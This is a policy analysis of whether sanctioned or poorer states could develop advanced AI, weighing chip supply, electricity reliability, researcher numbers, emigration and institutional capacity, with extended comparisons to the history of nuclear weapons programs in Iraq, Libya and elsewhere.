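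On these figures, 3,000 smuggled chips could train a model of GPT-4's size, though experiments and failed runs would add months or years. That is enough compute to train a model that lags behind the frontier, but no plausible amount of smuggling or unlicensed renting would give North Korea or Iran a frontier model.

### What a cluster does to a small grid

An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates that a data centre uses about twice the rated power of its chips, because servers, networking and cooling also need electricity. A cluster of 100,000 H100s therefore needs about 140 megawatts, within the usual range of 130 to 180. Running all year, such a cluster uses 1.1 to 1.6 terawatt-hours (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours), and a one-gigawatt site uses 8.8.

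| Country | Annual generation (terawatt-hours) | 100,000-chip cluster, share | One-gigawatt site, share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | 390 | under 0.5% | 2% |
| Pakistan | 130 | about 1% | 7% |
| North Korea | 25 | 5–6% | 35% |
| Cuba | 15 | 8–11% | 58% |
| Kenya | 14 | 8–11% | 63% |

The generation figures are approximate. South Korea's statistics agency estimated North Korea's output for 2023, and Cuba's figure is from the same year. The figures for Pakistan and Kenya cover the year to June 2025, and Iran's is for 2024, before the war.

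A cluster of 3,000 chips would need only about 4 megawatts, which any of these countries could supply, and even 100,000 chips would be a small load in Pakistan or Iran. But both have trouble delivering the power they generate. On 23 January 2023, a fault cut off power to nearly all of Pakistan, about 220 million people, for most of a day. Iran has been short of electricity every recent summer, by an estimated 14 gigawatts or more at the 2024 peak, and its government has closed offices and cut supplies to factories. Cuba's national grid collapsed five times between October 2024 and September 2025, and some provinces went without power for up to 20 hours a day. North Korea publishes no record of its blackouts, but satellite images show most of the country dark at night. It gets more than half of its power from dams, whose output falls in the dry winter.

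Interruptions do not ruin a training run by themselves. The chips work in step, so a fault in one part of a cluster usually stops the whole job, and developers expect this. While training its Llama 3 models on 16,384 chips, Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days, or one about every three hours. The software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the parameters and everything else it needs to resume, and after a failure the run restarts from the latest one. Power cuts cost more because the machines stay off until the supply returns. Roughly,

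share of time lost = (length of cut + restart time + half the interval between checkpoints) ÷ time from one cut to the next

If the power fails for 8 hours a day, restarting takes two hours and the cluster saves a checkpoint every hour, each cut also wipes out half an hour of work on average. The cluster then loses (8 + 2 + 0.5) ÷ 24, or 44% of its time, and the six-month run on 3,000 chips would take about eleven months. Even a five-minute cut every day would waste 11% of the time, nearly all of it on restarting and repeating lost work. Voltage swings can also damage equipment, and the cluster can disturb the grid. Meta reported that its power demand could change instantly by tens of megawatts as thousands of chips started or stopped together, and a small grid would have difficulty absorbing such changes.

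### Which shortage money can fix

Unreliable electricity is easier to fix with money than a lack of chips. Suppose a state owned 100,000 H100s in a place with daily 8-hour power cuts. The hardware would cost about $3.5 billion and lose about $1.1 billion in value each year, so leaving it idle 44% of the time would waste nearly $500 million a year. Diesel generators could cover the cuts for about $120 million a year, assuming 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, so any government that could afford the chips would find the generators worth buying.

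A state could also get generators and solar panels quickly, whereas a large new power station takes several years and a geothermal field often longer. xAI started up the first part of Colossus in 122 days, partly by using gas turbines on trailers. Pakistan imported about 17 gigawatts of solar panels in 2024, mostly for homes, farms and factories whose owners wanted to stop relying on the grid. But generators need fuel, which Cuba cannot reliably import. A 2017 United Nations resolution bans the sale of nearly all machinery and electrical equipment to North Korea, including generators, solar panels and servers.

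Kenya and other countries that BIS does not restrict can buy chips within months if the supplier has stock. An embargoed state could buy more smuggled chips by paying higher prices, but dealers might supply only a few thousand or tens of thousands before investigators noticed. To get more, the state would need Washington to change its policy, or it would need Chinese chips, which China's own companies also want. Even well-funded Chinese firms have trouble getting enough chips. DeepSeek's chief executive has said that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money.

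### Cheap energy and Kenya's data centre

Some poor countries have energy that nobody nearby can use, such as gas burned off at oil wells or steam fields far from any city. Using it for AI would probably save only a modest amount, though their governments often present it as an advantage. At Epoch AI's price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, power for a one-gigawatt site costs about $700 million a year, or 8% of the total annual cost of $8.5 billion. Even if the electricity were free, higher interest rates on a state's borrowing could easily cancel the saving.

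Spare power may matter more because it is available quickly than because it is cheap. Egan notes that American companies are short of energy for large data centres, so a country with a gigawatt ready to use might attract one of them. Pakistan contracted for far more power stations than its customers can pay to use, and in May 2025 it set aside 2 gigawatts of the surplus for bitcoin mining and AI data centres. The IMF objected to selling the power at a discount.

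Kenya has a stronger case, since geothermal plants supply more than 40% of its electricity and run day and night. In May 2024 Microsoft and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, announced $1 billion of investments in the country. The main project was a data centre powered by the Olkaria geothermal field, starting at 100 megawatts and growing to as much as a gigawatt. The first phase would use about 6% of the electricity Kenya now generates. A full gigawatt would use 63%, more than all its geothermal plants produce. Kenya's president said in late 2024 that parts of the country already had to go without power in the evenings. The Rift Valley may hold several times as much steam as Kenya now uses, but developers would have to drill for it and build the plants.

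The chips would cost far more than the geothermal power. At about $4 million per megawatt, 100 megawatts of new geothermal capacity would cost $400 million. Filling a data centre of that size with hardware at Colossus's prices would cost $2.3 billion, more than twice the whole announced package. The companies planned to open the first phase within two years of signing final agreements, but the talks reportedly stalled over how much of the capacity Kenya's government would promise to pay for each year. If the centre opens, it will house a region of Microsoft's cloud, and Kenyans will rent computing there from a foreign company.

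## Scientists and engineers

A state that has obtained chips and electricity still needs people who can use them to build a working model. Frontier companies publish their total staff but seldom say how many of them build models. The totals include salespeople, whom a government could do without if it wanted a model only for its own use. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*. OpenAI had roughly 4,500 in July, according to *OpenAI*, a chart of the company's leadership (Palazzolo, 2026). Fortune (2026) gave the same number in March and reported that OpenAI planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year, hiring mainly in product development, engineering, research and sales.

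The group that builds a single model is much smaller. OpenAI had 375 full-time employees when ChatGPT took off, Victor and Holmes reported. Its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 credits more than 250 people and lists their jobs. Some sourced the training text or designed the model's architecture. Others checked the chips for faulty arithmetic, kept the cluster running, or did what the report calls "training run babysitting". Other teams worked on post-training, evaluation and deployment. DeepSeek's report on V3 names about 200 people, including data annotators and business staff. A few hundred people with the right skills can therefore train a strong model.

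### Researchers in poor states

According to UNESCO, Russia has about 2,700 researchers per million inhabitants, Iran 1,600 and Pakistan 400, compared with more than 8,000 in South Korea. That amounts to nearly 400,000 researchers in Russia, 140,000 in Iran and almost 100,000 in Pakistan. Any of the three could staff a team of 300 many times over, but these totals cover every subject from agriculture to medicine, and very few of these researchers have ever run a computing job on a thousand chips.

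Counts of published papers also overstate the scientific strength of some weak states. Iran published about 2,000 papers in 2000 and more than 50,000 a year by the late 2010s, which put it among the world's twenty largest producers. Iranian universities commonly require doctoral students to publish, which inflates the number. High retraction rates are another reason for caution. In 2023 *Nature* listed Pakistan and Russia among the four countries with the highest rates, of the countries that had published more than 100,000 papers in two decades.

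Acceptance at a leading machine-learning conference is a better test. MacroPolo, a research group at the Paulson Institute in Chicago, traced where a sample of researchers with papers accepted at the 2019 NeurIPS conference had studied and worked. About 3% had earned their undergraduate degrees in Iran, a large share for a country of its income. Nearly 60% of the sample worked at American institutions, and Iran was not among the leading places of work. Iran's universities evidently teach some students well enough to reach the top of the field, and other countries then employ them.

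### Knowledge that documents do not carry

Much of what an AI developer needs to know is public, but papers and textbooks may not be enough to train a state's engineers. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that bomb designers depend on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people acquire by doing and pass on in person, such as how to ride a bicycle. They argue that if a generation of designers retired without successors, later ones would have to reinvent part of the craft, even with every blueprint at hand.

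They compared the histories of several weapons programs and interviewed designers at Los Alamos and Livermore, the two American weapons laboratories. In *Knowing Machines*, which includes a version of the paper, MacKenzie describes how the Soviet Union set out to copy the first American plutonium bomb from a detailed description supplied by a spy. The copy took four years, slightly longer than the original. Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, asked for 70 people but needed many times that number. Britain also began by copying, and its program took five years even though it had scientists who had worked at Los Alamos. Its 1944 plans called for fewer than 400 staff for reactors and weapons together, but by the start of 1952 it had more than 5,000, over 1,000 of them on weapons alone.

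Experienced nuclear weapon designers were rare even in the United States. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Mackenzie and Spinardi's newspaper summary of their research, puts the number of fully experienced ones at no more than a few dozen. The designers insisted that computer simulations could not replace their judgement.

There are good reasons to discount some of this evidence. Many of the designers wanted to keep nuclear testing legal, which gave them a motive to stress the importance of experience, although MacKenzie notes that colleagues who favoured a test ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge. The length of a program is also a poor measure of how hard the design was, because nearly every country also had to produce its own plutonium or uranium. Three of the four countries that followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs made that step faster than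 the Americans had. Tacit knowledge may matter most the first time an organisation attempts this kind of work.

Later nuclear weapons programs could buy much of the equipment that earlier ones had to invent. MacKenzie treats Iraq as a test of whether buying it is enough. Iraq had money, computers and a fairly large technical workforce, and it bought a great deal from Western companies, but after about fifteen years it had no bomb. Inspectors blamed a lack of skilled personnel. The 1981 Israeli air raid on Iraq's reactor complicates the comparison, because it pushed Iraq towards a harder way of making bomb material.

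Training a large model involves tacit knowledge too. In 2021 and 2022, Meta used about 1,000 chips to train OPT-175B, a model designed to match OpenAI's GPT-3 in size and purpose. Because of hardware faults, its engineers had to restart the run by hand at least 35 times in two months. Several times the error shot up instead of falling, so they went back to an earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate, which controls how far the parameters move at each step. They had to find out by trial which checkpoints were healthy enough to restart from.

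Meta then published the engineers' logbook, so anyone can now read about those failures. Free software also does much of what early teams wrote themselves, and a team can make most of its mistakes on small models, an option nuclear designers did not have for a full test. But leading companies have become more secretive. OpenAI's GPT-4 report gave neither the model's size nor the compute used.

People carry the missing knowledge between companies. Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*, and Palazzolo notes that many of OpenAI's technical staff came from Google, Nvidia and Meta. Researchers can also gain this knowledge within their own country. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution, an American research centre, found that more than half of the DeepSeek researchers whose careers they could trace had never studied or worked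 outside China. But China had dozens of companies training models where researchers could learn, and Pakistan has no such industry.

A newcomer to AI can therefore probably overcome its lack of tacit knowledge after several failed training runs. Each failure would set back a state with few chips by months. A run of GPT-4's size would take six months on 3,000 smuggled chips, so three failures would take a year and a half.

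### Why a few brilliant people are not enough

A list of the prerequisites for a bomb by Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, puts physicists and chemists next to processing plants, money and institutions that can manage a large construction project. A program that lacks any one of them may produce nothing. The economist Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, built a model of production around this idea. He named it after the rubber seals that failed on the space shuttle *Challenger*, which had thousands of other parts. His formula is

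expected output = kᵃ × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × n × B

where n is the number of tasks and q is the quality of the work on each, meaning the share of the product's full value that is left, on average, after the worker has done it. The letter k is the amount of capital, a says how strongly output responds to capital, and B is what each worker would produce with one unit of capital if nobody made mistakes. Because the formula multiplies the q's, small faults compound. The table applies it to a project with 20 tasks and leaves capital aside.

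| Team | Share of full value |
|---|---|
| 99% quality at every task | 0.82 |
| 95% at every task | 0.36 |
| 95% at 16 tasks, perfect at 4 | 0.44 |
| 99% at 19 tasks, 50% at 1 | 0.41 |

Replacing four of the weaker team's twenty workers with flawless ones raises its output only from 0.36 to 0.44, because the other sixteen still make mistakes. One bad department, perhaps the one that buys equipment or maintains the power supply, halves the output of an otherwise excellent team. Kremer assumes that two mediocre workers cannot replace a good one, so hiring more people does not help.

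The model also explains why able people gather in the same places. Replacing a 95% engineer with a 99% one adds 0.033 to the output of a team that does everything else at 99%, but only 0.015 to a team at 95%. The better team gains more than twice as much, so it can pay the engineer more. Bottlenecks also weaken the incentive to study. In Kremer's example, halving the quality of both machine maintenance and accounting across an economy cuts output, and the reward for skill in every other job, by 75%.

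Kremer's basic model applies only partly to AI development. It gives a worker one attempt at each task, while a developer can often notice a mistake and try again. If every task allowed a second attempt and the team always spotted its failures, a 95% worker would succeed 99.75% of the time, and the 20-task project would keep about 95% of its value. Second attempts use compute, however, so the companies with the most chips can retry most often. Some mistakes are also hard to spot, such as test questions that have leaked into the training text and make an AI model look better than it is. Research also differs from car manufacture because a single good idea can raise the value of the whole project, and a rival may publish that idea for free. Kremer's model therefore describes a large training run better than it describes the search for new methods.

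### How many people leave

A country can lose engineers faster than it trains them, but the losses are hard to count. Stanford University's Iran 2040 project searched bibliographic data for Iranian names and estimated in 2020 that about 110,000 scholars of Iranian origin worked abroad, equal to roughly a third of the research workforce at home. This count includes emigrants' children, so it overstates how many scholars Iran trained. Michael Finn of the Oak Ridge Institute used American tax records, which are more reliable but cover only one destination. He found that 92% of Iranians who earned science and engineering doctorates in the United States in 2006 were still there five years later.

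Iran's paper count rose throughout this period because its universities enrolled graduate students faster than the country lost them to emigration. But many of the people best able to train new researchers left.

Russia's losses came more suddenly. At the end of 2022 its digital minister said that about 100,000 IT specialists, around a tenth of the workforce in IT companies, had left and not returned, though most still worked for Russian employers. Johannes Wachs, who studies software communities, made an independent count using GitHub, a site for sharing code. In February 2021 he had recorded the locations that active developers listed there, and he checked the same accounts after the invasion of Ukraine. By November 2022, 11.1% of the Russian developers listed a new country, against 2.8% of those in comparable countries nearby. Another 13.2% had hidden their location, so the true share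 who left may be higher. Those who left had been more active and better connected to other developers than those who stayed.

The effect on Russian science is harder to isolate. The number of Russian papers in international databases has fallen since 2022, but the government also suspended its rule that researchers publish in journals indexed there, and some foreign partners ended joint work.

Cuba's loss is probably the largest relative to its population. Its statistics office put the population at about 11.1 million at the end of 2021 and 9.7 million three years later, and independent demographers think the fall was steeper. There seems to be no comparable count of engineers who left. The number of doctors fell from about 106,000 to 75,000 over the same years, although part of that decline came from doctors who left medicine for better-paid work inside Cuba.

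The best recent evidence on the damage to research comes from Ukraine. The economists Ina Ganguli and Fabian Waldinger found that Ukrainian scientists published about 10% fewer papers after the invasion, and that about 5% of the most prolific were publishing with a foreign affiliation. A survey of some 2,500 Ukrainian scientists in late 2022 found that 18.5% had left the country. The survey figure is higher partly because a paper often appears a year or more after its author has moved.

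Waldinger compared how German universities were affected by the Nazis' dismissal of Jewish and dissident scientists and by Allied bombing. Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output four times as much as losing 10% of its buildings. Departments recovered from the bombing, but the effects of losing scientists lasted for decades. A state that waits for better times to rebuild its research staff may by then have lost the people who could train new scientists.

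### States that close the border

A dictatorship can keep its scientists by force. East Germany lost about 17,000 engineers and technicians to the West between 1954 and 1961, and the Berlin Wall then stopped nearly all such departures. The Soviet Union restricted emigration and ran special schools for mathematically gifted children. After it collapsed, more than 1,000 of its mathematicians, close to a tenth of the total, moved abroad, which suggests that the restrictions had kept many of them from leaving. North Korea has a similar policy today. Exit controls achieve little without the schools. Eritrea also requires its citizens to get permission to leave, but it has no comparable body of scientists, and many Eritreans flee anyway.

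Closing the border also keeps out the knowledge that returning scientists bring. *The First Compute Arms Race* (Yang, 2025) describes how travel helped early computer weather forecasting, another field in which poor countries had too little computing power. In 1952 a young Japanese researcher, Kanzaburo Gambo, went to Princeton for two years to work with the leading group. When he returned, he and his professor started a monthly seminar to teach the methods. Many of the graduate students were so poorly funded that they worked as tutors, and almost a dozen of them later moved to American universities. Japan's weather agency nevertheless began computer forecasts in 1959, the year it got its first computer. Sweden gained more, because the eminent meteorologist Carl-Gustaf Rossby came home from the United States and invited his colleagues to follow. In 1954 Sweden became the first country to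 produce such forecasts in real time.

A closed state gives up these gains to avoid the losses. That was acceptable for building a bomb, since the Soviet Union and China both succeeded without hiring anyone from an earlier program. But AI methods change every few months, so a researcher who cannot travel or talk freely to foreigners falls behind faster.

### Whether AI systems can replace the missing people

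Models now write most of the code at some AI companies. Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. The company's average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, the blogger thezvi writes that the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", or having AI systems build their successors, and that the company says it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

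These are a company's own numbers in a document meant to sell shares, and the volume of code is a poor measure of research. Suppose coding took half of a researcher's time in 2024, and models have made it 45 times faster while the other work takes as long as before. The whole job then takes 0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 45 = 0.51 of the old time, so the researcher works about twice as fast. Self-assessment can also mislead. In early 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had sped them up. Models have improved a lot since then, but the trial is a reason to want measurements from outside the companies.

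Anthropic's staff also grew more than fivefold while its models took over the coding. The company would have had little reason to hire so many people if models could already do the whole job, though some of the new employees work in sales or customer service.

Even partial help from AI could be valuable to a weak team. In Kremer's formula, suppose that AI raises the quality of 15 of the 20 tasks from 95% to 99%. The weak team's output rises from 0.36 to 0.67 of full value, and the strong team, at 0.82, goes from 2.3 times as productive to 1.2 times. If the leaders' better models raised the strong team's quality on the same 15 tasks to 99.9%, the ratio would be 1.4, still well below 2.3. The weak team would then be limited by the five tasks that AI cannot improve, which are likely to include deciding which experiment to run and recognising that a result is wrong.

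Sanctioned states cannot count on access to the best closed models, so they would have to run open-weight ones on their own chips. Each copy of Kimi K3 would need at least 35 H100s, so a state with 3,000 H100s could run at most 85 copies, each serving several users at once. Running that many would leave no chips for training.

Cheap AI systems that can do research would make compute scarcer relative to researchers. Every idea still needs an experiment, and a laboratory with ten times as many ideas but the same number of chips would have to leave most of them untested. An extra chip would then add more than before, and an extra engineer less. Company spending is consistent with this. Compute already took most of Anthropic's spending in 2025, and Mint reports $900.9 billion of long-term commitments, mostly for computing, or about $170 million per employee. But much of that capacity will serve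 customers, so these commitments are not proof that research is short of chips. First-rate scientists and engineers would also keep some of their value, because good judgement can save compute by ruling out bad experiments in advance.

Russia and Iran train good mathematicians and pay them far less than American companies do, which is one of the few cost advantages the two countries have in AI. Automating the work of scientists and engineers makes that advantage less valuable and a shortage of chips more damaging.

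## How weak institutions slow or wreck large technical projects

A government can have money, equipment and able engineers and still fail to turn them into a working system. Nuclear weapons programs offer the best evidence on why, because several badly governed states tried for decades to build a bomb and outsiders later learned what went wrong. Political scientists who have studied the failed programs in Iraq and Libya agree that the institutions were at fault but disagree about how.

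### How meddling ruins a project

Jacques Hymans argued in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012) that a nuclear project depends heavily on how well the state manages it, which depends largely on the state's institutions. Building a bomb requires many scientists and engineers to do exacting work for years. Hymans thinks they do it well when the state gives them ample resources, lets them control how they work and wins their commitment, usually by appealing to national pride.

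A ruler who wants a nuclear bomb is tempted to make technical decisions himself or give them to someone he trusts. Hymans uses two terms from the sociologist Max Weber to explain why some rulers resist this temptation. In a legal-rational state, professional officials work by rules, and a leader who overrides their technical decisions suffers politically. In a neopatrimonial state, personal loyalty to the ruler matters more than formal office, so he can interfere easily and his officials expect him to. Real states fall between these two types.

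Interference harms a project through its effect on the staff. The ruler's appointees choose methods for political reasons, set impossible deadlines and promote people who agree with them. Good specialists lose heart, leave, or join factions that compete to look productive. Hymans adds in his 2013 essay *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* that a neopatrimonial ruler is likely to interfere more the more he wants the bomb. A dictatorship may therefore gain less than it expects from making one project its top priority, because the extra money comes with extra supervision by people who do not understand the work. Hymans expects such states to take much longer and fail more often than most security analysts assume, though he does not claim that they cannot build a bomb.

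### The record of seventeen projects

Hymans based his data on a list by the political scientists Sonali Singh and Christopher Way. He counted only states whose leaders had decided to build a bomb, leaving out those that merely explored the possibility. He measured each project from that decision until the state tested a bomb successfully, deployed untested weapons or gave up.

| Project | Began | Years | Result |
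|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 3 | success |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 4 | success |
| Britain | 1946 | 6 | success |
| France | 1954 | 6 | success |
| China | 1955 | 9 | success |
| Israel | 1958 | 15 | success |
| India | 1964 | 10 | success |
| Libya | 1970 | 33 | abandoned |
| South Korea | 1970 | 8 | abandoned |
| Pakistan | 1972 | 18 | success |
| South Africa | 1974 | 5 | success |
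| Yugoslavia | 1974 | 13 | abandoned |
| Brazil | 1978 | 12 | abandoned |
| North Korea | 1980 | 29 | success |
| Iraq | 1982 | 9 | abandoned |
| Iran | 1985 | 26 when Hymans wrote | uncertain |
| Syria | 2001 | 6 | abandoned |

All seven projects that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Only three of the ten that began later had succeeded, and those three took about 17 years on average. The technology had become more familiar by then, and nearly all the later states had already run a research reactor.

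Several entries depend on Hymans's judgement. Singh and Way listed Argentina as pursuing a bomb from 1978 to 1990, but he left it out because his own research found no weapons project there. He counted Yugoslavia, which they had treated as only exploring the idea, because its president ordered a bomb in 1974. He added Syria, whose project outsiders learned of only in 2007. For North Korea he used the 2009 test because he considered the 2006 one a failure. India's entry is also a judgement, since its project officially aimed at a "peaceful" explosive. These choices make little difference to the results. With Argentina in and Yugoslavia out, the later record would still be three successes in ten, and using 2006 for North Korea would shorten the later average by only a year. Many historians think Israel had usable weapons by 1967, which would make the early projects slightly faster.

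Iran has come much closer to a bomb since Hymans wrote. He said in a 2012 interview (Keck, *Jacques E. C. Hymans*) that Iran would not find it easy to get from 20% enriched uranium to the roughly 90% needed for a bomb. Iran reached 60% in 2021, by which point most of the enrichment work is done. Iran Watch's *The Next North Korea?*, which followed an October 2023 meeting of experts, reported that Iran had enough material for at least five weapons if it enriched the uranium further.

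In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites for 12 days. The bombing destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's enrichment plants except one at Isfahan, which Iran has not let inspectors see, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The war that began on 28 February 2026 also damaged nuclear sites, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that the agency has lost track of 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The agency cannot rule out that Iran has diverted some of it, but that is not evidence of diversion.

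After 41 years Iran still has no known bomb, which fits Hymans's pattern of slow projects. But American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had stopped designing weapons in 2003. The data don't distinguish a state that chooses to stop just short of a bomb from one that cannot manage the work, and both are classed as slow.

### Iraq's wasted decade

Natural uranium contains less than 1% uranium-235, the form that sustains an explosive chain reaction. Enrichment, which increases that share, is usually one of the hardest steps in making a bomb.

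In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor France had supplied to Iraq. The physicist Jeremy Bernstein, writing in The New York Review of Books, considers the raid essentially pointless because the reactor was badly suited to making plutonium for bombs. Afterwards Saddam Hussein ordered a secret weapons project, and Hymans writes that Iraq's scientists, angry at the attack, took it up with enthusiasm. One of its leaders was Jafar Dhia Jafar, a British-trained physicist whom the regime had put under house arrest after he defended a colleague it had tortured.

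Jafar's team tried to enrich uranium with a method American engineers had used during the Second World War. The method sends a beam of electrically charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter uranium-235 more sharply. In a published discussion of Hymans's book, the political scientist Gaurav Kampani attributes much of the delay to Jafar himself, because he rejected a central part of the proven American design and restricted contact between groups of staff (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013, *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3*).

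The leaders of Iraq's nuclear weapons project hid its problems from Saddam. *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2016) summarises the archival research and fieldwork behind her book *Unclear Physics*. In 1985 the leading scientists promised Saddam a major breakthrough by 1990 without specifying what it would be. By 1987 they knew they would miss the date. They shouted at one another and reorganised the project, but no one told Saddam. When they could no longer hide the delay, they blamed another agency, run by Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, and Saddam gave Kamel the whole project.

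Kamel had no technical training. *You Can't Always Get What You Want* (Hibbs, 2013), a review of Hymans's book, describes how Kamel pushed the magnetic method aside in favour of gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms move outwards. He set unrealistic deadlines and bought equipment on the black market, which exposed the work to foreign scrutiny. Braut-Hegghammer adds that he threatened to jail anyone who caused delays on purpose but never carried out the threat.

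Two weeks after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, Kamel ordered a crash effort to make one bomb from highly enriched uranium that France and Russia had supplied years earlier. That autumn he falsely told Saddam that success was close. While American aircraft bombed Iraq in the 1991 war, the regime made its top nuclear staff stay inside their facilities as human shields. The war ended the project, which had cost about $1 billion and produced tiny amounts of enriched uranium, none of it good enough for a bomb.

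### Libya's unopened crates

Libya had oil money but very few scientists. In the 1970s Muammar Gaddafi dismantled most of its state institutions in what he called a cultural revolution. The IAEA sent instructors to teach nuclear physics and engineering, but Bernstein recounts that nobody came to the lectures and the instructors gave up. Libya hired foreigners instead, many of them Egyptians. Some Egyptians went on strike during the 1977 conflict between Egypt and Libya and apparently won better conditions.

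Braut-Hegghammer writes that little worked in Libya's nuclear program, including the telephones and photocopiers. Scientists often failed to turn up, and the regime could not easily dismiss them because it had no replacements. Staff left expensive instruments in their boxes for fear that the unsteady electricity supply would ruin them. Sand clogged the cooling pipes of the Soviet-built research reactor. Scientists spent the 1980s trying to make centrifuges without producing a working one.

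Gaddafi then tried to buy his way past these problems. After failing to get a finished weapon from China, he turned in the late 1990s to A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who ran a smuggling network. Khan's network sold him a complete kit for an enrichment plant and the plans for a Chinese bomb. By October 2000, Gaddafi's staff had installed one complete centrifuge. Gaddafi gave up in 2003, and Hymans notes that inspectors found much of the equipment still in its original packing. Libya later told the inspectors that it had nobody competent to judge the bomb plans.

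### Too much control or too little

Hymans blames rulers who interfere, while Braut-Hegghammer blames states that cannot plan a complex project or check whether it is working. In her account, dictators who rule through personal loyalty weaken institutions to protect themselves. *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons*, from CISAC, a Stanford University research centre, describes how Saddam split the Iraqi state into rival pieces and Gaddafi dismantled Libya's institutions. As a result, neither man knew how his nuclear project was going, and their scientists mostly ran the work without interference from the top.

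If Hymans is right, a ruler who leaves his scientists alone has removed the main obstacle, but Braut-Hegghammer's explanation implies that scientists left alone in a weak state will drift, quarrel and report progress they haven't made. The Libyan case supports her, since the trouble there was that nobody made people come to work. The first five years in Iraq do too, because Saddam stayed largely out of the way and the team still achieved little.

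Hymans and Braut-Hegghammer disagree most sharply about Iraq after 1987. Hymans thinks Kamel stifled a project that had slowly begun to make progress. Braut-Hegghammer thinks the reorganised project was starting to progress, partly because Kamel ignored Saddam's ban on foreign help, and that Iraq would most likely have had a bomb by the mid-1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait. Hymans objects that the invasion came from the same ruler and the same way of governing, so one cannot leave it out when judging the project. That is reasonable as a judgement on Saddam, but it does not show that the engineers would have failed without the invasion.

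Another explanation is that neither ruler cared enough. The Vienna research centre VCDNP, in its summary of a 2017 seminar, presents this as Braut-Hegghammer's main reason for the failures. That explanation is hard to reconcile with Hymans's claim that a ruler's enthusiasm makes interference worse.

### Yugoslavia's emigrants and Argentina's fusion fraud

When India's 1974 nuclear test prompted Josip Broz Tito to order a weapon, Yugoslavia had too few people able or willing to make one. Tito had supported nuclear research since the late 1940s, and many young Yugoslavs later trained in Western laboratories. But thousands of scientists and engineers, including several of the program's founders, chose careers abroad. Some of those who stayed worked against a bomb. The physicist Ivan Supek became a well-known anti-nuclear campaigner, and two engineers went on to direct the IAEA's safeguards department.

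Argentina's fusion project illustrates how a ruler who has fallen out with his own scientists can lose the means of spotting a fraud. Juan Perón wanted to industrialise the country with the help of scientists from defeated Germany, and he chose the Austrian physicist Ronald Richter to achieve controlled nuclear fusion, which no laboratory had done. Richter had published nothing in a peer-reviewed journal, and Argentine physicists, whom Perón had bypassed, regarded him as a fraud. Perón paid for a laboratory on Huemul, an island in an Andean lake, and announced in 1951 that Richter had succeeded, but Richter had misread his experiment. The government eventually sent independent scientists to inspect the laboratory and closed it in 1952. The project was not aimed directly at a bomb and does not appear among Hymans's seventeen.

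### What the critics dispute

In the 2013 roundtable, Matthew Fuhrmann, a political scientist who studies nuclear assistance, agreed that projects go faster when rulers respect scientists, but doubted that the type of state explains which rulers do. Stalin's Soviet Union was neopatrimonial, yet only the United States built a bomb faster, and Mao's China also protected its bomb scientists. The United States scores below Britain, France, South Africa and Israel on Hymans's index of government capacity, yet it built its bomb fastest. Fuhrmann also thought Hymans dismissed the strength of a leader's motives too quickly. The United States was fighting a world war when it built its bomb, whereas Brazil's leaders felt less need for one as the country's surroundings became safer.

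Kampani asked why Iraq succeeded with chemical weapons and missiles under the same ruler. A general failure of institutions should have harmed those programs too, so he put more weight on Iraq's shortage of skilled staff and its weak industry. He also suggested that the basic difficulty is that political leaders lack the knowledge to judge technical work. They rely on institutions such as peer review to judge it for them, and secrecy keeps those institutions out.

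Hymans replied that "institutions are not destiny". A gifted manager can shield his staff in a bad system, as happened in China, while Kamel made a bad system worse. He welcomed Kampani's verdict that neopatrimonial rule does not by itself make a project fail. He agreed that his index of government capacity was crude, and he corrected the book's figure for its correlation with project efficiency from 0.77 to −0.57. The negative sign presumably means that more capable governments took fewer years. The square of the corrected figure is 0.32, so the index would account for about a third of the variation between projects.

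The reply makes the theory more believable but harder to test. If a neopatrimonial state builds a bomb quickly, a historian can usually find a good manager or a more orderly faction to credit, and if it fails, the historian can blame the ruler. A fair test would require rating each state's institutions before looking at the outcome.

### Treaties, air strikes and a small sample

Hymans divides his fast projects from his slow ones at 1970, the year the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force. Most countries have since promised not to build nuclear weapons and to accept inspections, which could also explain the slowdown. Hymans replies that inspections were weak until the early 1990s. Officials learned of Iraq's large secret project only after the Gulf War, and by then it had already spent years making little progress.

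Export controls are a stronger rival explanation. Supplier countries tightened them after India's 1974 test, which pushed later projects towards smugglers. Hymans told Keck that controls have had an effect in recent years, but he thinks most of the states concerned found ways around them. The Libyan crates suggest that getting the equipment was not always the main obstacle. Money does not explain the pattern either, since the states that succeeded were on average poorer per head at the start than those that failed.

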